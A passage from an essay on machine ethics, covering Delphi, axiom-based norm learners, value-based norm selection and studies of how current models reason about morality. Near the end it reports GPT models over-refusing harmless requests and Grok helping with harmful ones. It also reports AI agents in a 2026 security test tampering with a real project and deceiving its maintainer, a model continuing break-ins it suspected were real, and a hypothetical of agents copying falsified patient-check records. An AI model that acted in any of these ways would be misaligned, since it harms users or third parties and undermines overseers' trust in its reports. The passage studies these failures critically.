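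Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a descriptive model, one that captures what people think. Talat and colleagues' main criticism, which would apply even if the data were perfect, is that a system that produces a verdict on any situation is prescribing, whatever its makers call it. Suppose 70 out of 100 people accept an act and 30 think it wrong. A system that answers "it's okay" instead of "most of these people accept it" is giving a verdict rather than describing their views, and it leaves out the 30 who disagreed.

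Averaging moral judgments causes a further problem. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality this way, because moral questions, unlike the weight of an ox, have no answer that anyone can check. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have right answers, but averaging would be unreliable even if such answers exist. Averaging cancels out errors only when some people guess too high and others too low, so a prejudice shared by most of the crowd will remain in the average.

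Talat and colleagues also object that nobody is accountable for Delphi's verdicts. The crowdworkers can't control how the system recombines their answers, and a person harmed by a verdict has no one to argue with. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy" and would prefer machines that are safe the way a seat belt is, without attempting moral reasoning. That is good advice for many tools, but a care-home robot deciding whether to enter a silent resident's room can't avoid making a judgment.

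### The reply and the later version

Jiang and colleagues defend the project partly on practical grounds. AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening résumés, and the researchers think regulation and human supervision can't fully keep up with the systems' speed and scale.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi more modestly, as a system that predicts the moral judgments of US participants. The researchers acknowledge that these participants were mostly educated, white crowdworkers, and they don't endorse the judgments as correct. They write that Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on anyone's ethical decisions. They concede a good deal to the critics, but they still call their data a moral textbook.

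The researchers give two reasons for starting with a crowd's judgments instead of a list of principles. First, principles conflict in real cases, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and machines have trouble applying abstract rules. Second, a large collection of other people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They mix moral judgments with conventions on purpose, citing recent work in moral psychology that finds no coherent distinction between the two.

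One test in the paper shows how hard it is to separate description from prescription. The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them overall, and with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall disagreement rate dropped to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have been descriptions of how the world treats poor people. But a user who asked about poor people's rights and got "no" could not tell whether the answer described an injustice or endorsed it.

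Jiang and colleagues accept that a crowd passes on its prejudices, and they look to Rawls's later work for a remedy. Rawls came to think that ethics has to use principles of justice and common judgments to correct each other, a method he called reflective equilibrium.

The researchers built a hybrid system to test this. It breaks a situation into parts, rewords it in several ways, and collects Delphi's verdict on each version. It then adds verdicts from ten general rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and marks which verdicts contradict each other. Finally, it looks for the overall judgment that leaves the least contradiction. For "mass genocide for greater good", achieving a greater good gets a positive verdict, but the verdicts on killing outweigh it. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on extreme questions that users had asked in order to trip Delphi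 up, and 2% less accurate on ordinary ones.

### Axioms that teachers cannot overrule

Olson thinks correcting a crowd's mistakes after the fact is not enough. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter, and within a day it was posting abuse about feminists and transgender people. Olson argues that any system that learns its norms only from data depends on luck. If its data happen to be good, it will have the right moral beliefs, but it would have learned the opposite beliefs just as readily from bad data.

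Olson proposes giving the learner a few basic moral principles and having it check every norm it hears against them. The learner would then treat a claim that people should hate some group as evidence of what the speaker's community thinks, but not as a reason to agree. It could still learn norms that the principles don't address, such as wearing a suit to a meeting.

Olson and Forbus built such a system by extending their earlier program, which learned norms from English sentences. They gave it five axioms. Four forbid harming an agent, treating people unfairly, limiting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping others. If somebody tells the program that kicking dogs is good, it looks up its stored facts about kicking and dogs, infers that kicking a dog harms an agent, and concludes that kicking dogs is forbidden. Its axioms always override what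 people tell it, no matter how many of them disagree.

To test the program, the researchers took 109 situations from psychologists' questionnaires and reversed the judgments. In this "Inverted World", everyone teaches that people ought to hit each other, eat with their fingers and talk back to their teachers. A good learner should reject the reversed moral rules and adopt the reversed conventions.

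| | Moral cases judged correctly (of 34) | Reversed conventions learned (of 75) |
|---|---|---|
| With axioms | 28 | 74 |
| Without axioms | 0 | 75 |

The program with axioms rejected only one convention, talking back to a teacher, which it classed as harm. It got all 27 moral cases based on prohibitions right but six of the seven based on the duty to help wrong, so bad teachers could still persuade it that it shouldn't help an injured person.

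The reason lies in the logic. If every case of x is also a case of y, then:

- a ban on y is also a ban on x
- a duty to do x is also a duty to do y

Kicking a dog is a case of harming, so the ban on harming covers it. Sharing is a case of helping, but a duty to help doesn't create a duty to share, because one can help in other ways. Olson and Forbus suggest more specific duties, such as donating once a year, but each one would make the axioms more like a list of local rules.

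The axioms can also conflict with other duties. A surgeon has to cut a patient to cure her, so the same rules can make harming her both forbidden and obligatory. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they reveal real dilemmas, which the system could settle by comparing degrees of harm.

The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not that it would protect a machine in practice. When the program's knowledge lacked a concept the axioms needed, the researchers added it by hand. When the psychologists disagreed about whether a rule was moral or conventional, the researchers chose the label that fit their axioms. They also reversed the judgments but not the facts. A corrupt teacher could instead tell the program that some people aren't agents, or that whipping doesn't hurt them. Defenders of slavery made similar claims, and an axiom against harming agents offers no protection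 if the program believes them.

Olson anticipates another objection, that an axiom is just one more thing somebody told the machine, and that the programmer has only given herself more authority than its other teachers. He answers that the axioms should be very abstract, so that they depend less on any one society. That helps, but abstract axioms leave more to the machine's beliefs about what counts as harm. Olson doesn't claim to have settled the objection.

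### Choosing norms by the values they serve

Another approach starts earlier, by choosing which norms a community of people or machines should have. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, assume that a policy maker has a list of acceptable norms, knows which values each one promotes or undermines, and can rank the values. At an airport border, for example, one norm might require passengers to show their passports and another might let them cross freely. A society that ranks safety above free movement would choose the first. The chosen norms must not exclude each other or make each other redundant.

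In the simplest numerical version, each value v gets a weight w(v), and each norm n gets a score d(n, v) for how much it promotes or undermines that value. The total for a set of norms is

Σ d(n, v) × w(v),

summed over all the norms and values, and the method picks the permissible set with the highest total.

This has the same drawback as adding up small discourtesies. Suppose a care-home robot has time either to check on every resident each evening, which fully promotes safety (weight 10), or to do six small chores, each of which fully promotes tidiness (weight 2). The chores total 12 and the checks only 10, so the robot would do the chores.

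Serramia and colleagues therefore prefer a method without numbers. It ranks norms by the most important values they promote, then compares sets of norms starting with the best norm in each, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter. The evening check now outranks any number of chores. But a strict ranking can err in the opposite direction. If safety always comes first, a norm that makes residents slightly safer could beat a dozen that would make them much happier.

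The method can also be used with any ranking of values. A government that ranked racial purity above freedom could use it to find the norms that best served racial purity, unless someone had already removed those norms from the list.

None of these methods derives its moral premises from facts about norms alone. Delphi's premises come from crowdworkers and from the researchers who chose the collections, and the hybrid version adds Gert's rules. Olson and Forbus wrote their own axioms, while Serramia and colleagues leave the ranking of values to a policy maker. Children also get their first moral ideas from other people, so this isn't a weakness specific to machines. But it matters whether others can see and dispute the premises, which a reader can do with five axioms but not realistically with 1.7 million judgments.

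### How well current models reason about ethics

Delphi's results are old, and language models have since become much better at discussing moral questions. Moor proposed judging a machine's ethical competence mainly by how well it justifies its decisions, because people disagree too much about the decisions themselves. Most research has not followed his advice. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. A system could do well on such tests by predicting people's mistakes along with their sound judgments.

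In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes several attempts to test the reasoning itself. He allows that some dilemmas may have no single right answer. An answer passes if it is well argued and falls within the range that people in a liberal democracy could find acceptable. This standard is also a moral premise, which he takes from Rawls.

In one study, Lazar's group gave models 1,000 short written cases and asked them to pick out the morally relevant facts. When the group added distracting details and surrounding conversations, all but one very small model still picked out largely the same facts. In another study, the group responded to a benchmark for which philosophers had written detailed scoring guides. The best models had scored 60% to 70% against these guides, which made them look mediocre. But when the group asked models to write their own guides,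 these matched the philosophers' guides by up to 89% and contained fewer ambiguous criteria.

Lazar concludes that current models probably reason about morality better than the median person, and that reasoning well about a single written case is a solved or solvable problem. Such a model would probably count as an explicit ethical agent on Moor's test, at least on paper. Lazar also points out the main limitation, which is that whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already noticed most of what matters.

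The models did worse when they had to recognize that a rule didn't deserve obedience. Lazar's group collected requests for help getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, where helping would harm nobody, and added requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. Grok made the opposite mistake and helped with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two somewhat better. Lazar attributes the GPT models' refusals to their training rather than a lack of ability. Such a model would know many norms but still be a poor guide in a society where some of them are unjust.

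The models' values also weren't very consistent. The group wrote 100 sets of seven outcomes, each set ordered from worst to best, and had models choose between these and unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers the third outcome in a set to some alternative should prefer the seventh at least as often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for this kind of consistency, compared with 10% for a model that had only learned to predict text. Lazar considers consistency essential for trusting a model in unfamiliar situations, because an inconsistent model's next judgment is hard to predict from its past ones.

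### Knowing that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognize and understand moral reasons from the disposition to act on them, and most of his group's work concerns the ability. He remarks that people who want to behave better don't usually start by getting a PhD in moral philosophy.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which of the two was missing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running a routine cybersecurity test. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that AI agents tried to tamper with a software project outside the test and to deceive its maintainer. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, the institute said at first that it couldn't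 be certain whether the agent understood that its actions were real.

If the agent thought the maintainer was part of a fictional exercise, it misread its context, and its moral knowledge may have been sound. If it understood that the person was real, it either failed to see the harm or saw it and went ahead. Asking the model about such an attack in a separate conversation wouldn't show which of these happened. A model that condemns the attack when asked may not consider whether it is wrong while working on a task, or may consider it and go ahead anyway.

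Two other cases are clearer evidence of a gap between knowledge and conduct. In *PrivacyLens*, models were better at judging whether to share a secret when asked directly than when writing an email. When Anthropic replayed its own models' break-ins with stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that possibility far more often, which should have stopped it, but it went ahead about as often as before.

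### When other agents set a bad example

An agent's conduct can also depend on how those around it behave. The newcomers in *Reading the Room* copied their hosts' habits whether or not the group enforced them. None of those habits was dishonest, but an agent that copies this freely might also copy cheating.

An agent could learn to cheat by learning norms correctly. If a group accepts a cheater, that is evidence that the group doesn't demand honesty, and an agent trying to fit in would adjust its behavior accordingly. If the group rejects the cheater, that should correct an agent that is learning norms, but it might do little to stop one that merely copies.

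An axiom against cheating, like the one Olson and Forbus use, might help an agent resist a bad example, but only if the agent consulted it before acting and recognized the shortcut as cheating. Testing agents individually wouldn't reveal that they follow bad examples. A hospital could approve each agent after watching it work alone, then find that a single accepted shortcut, such as recording a patient check that never took place, had spread to most of the other agents.
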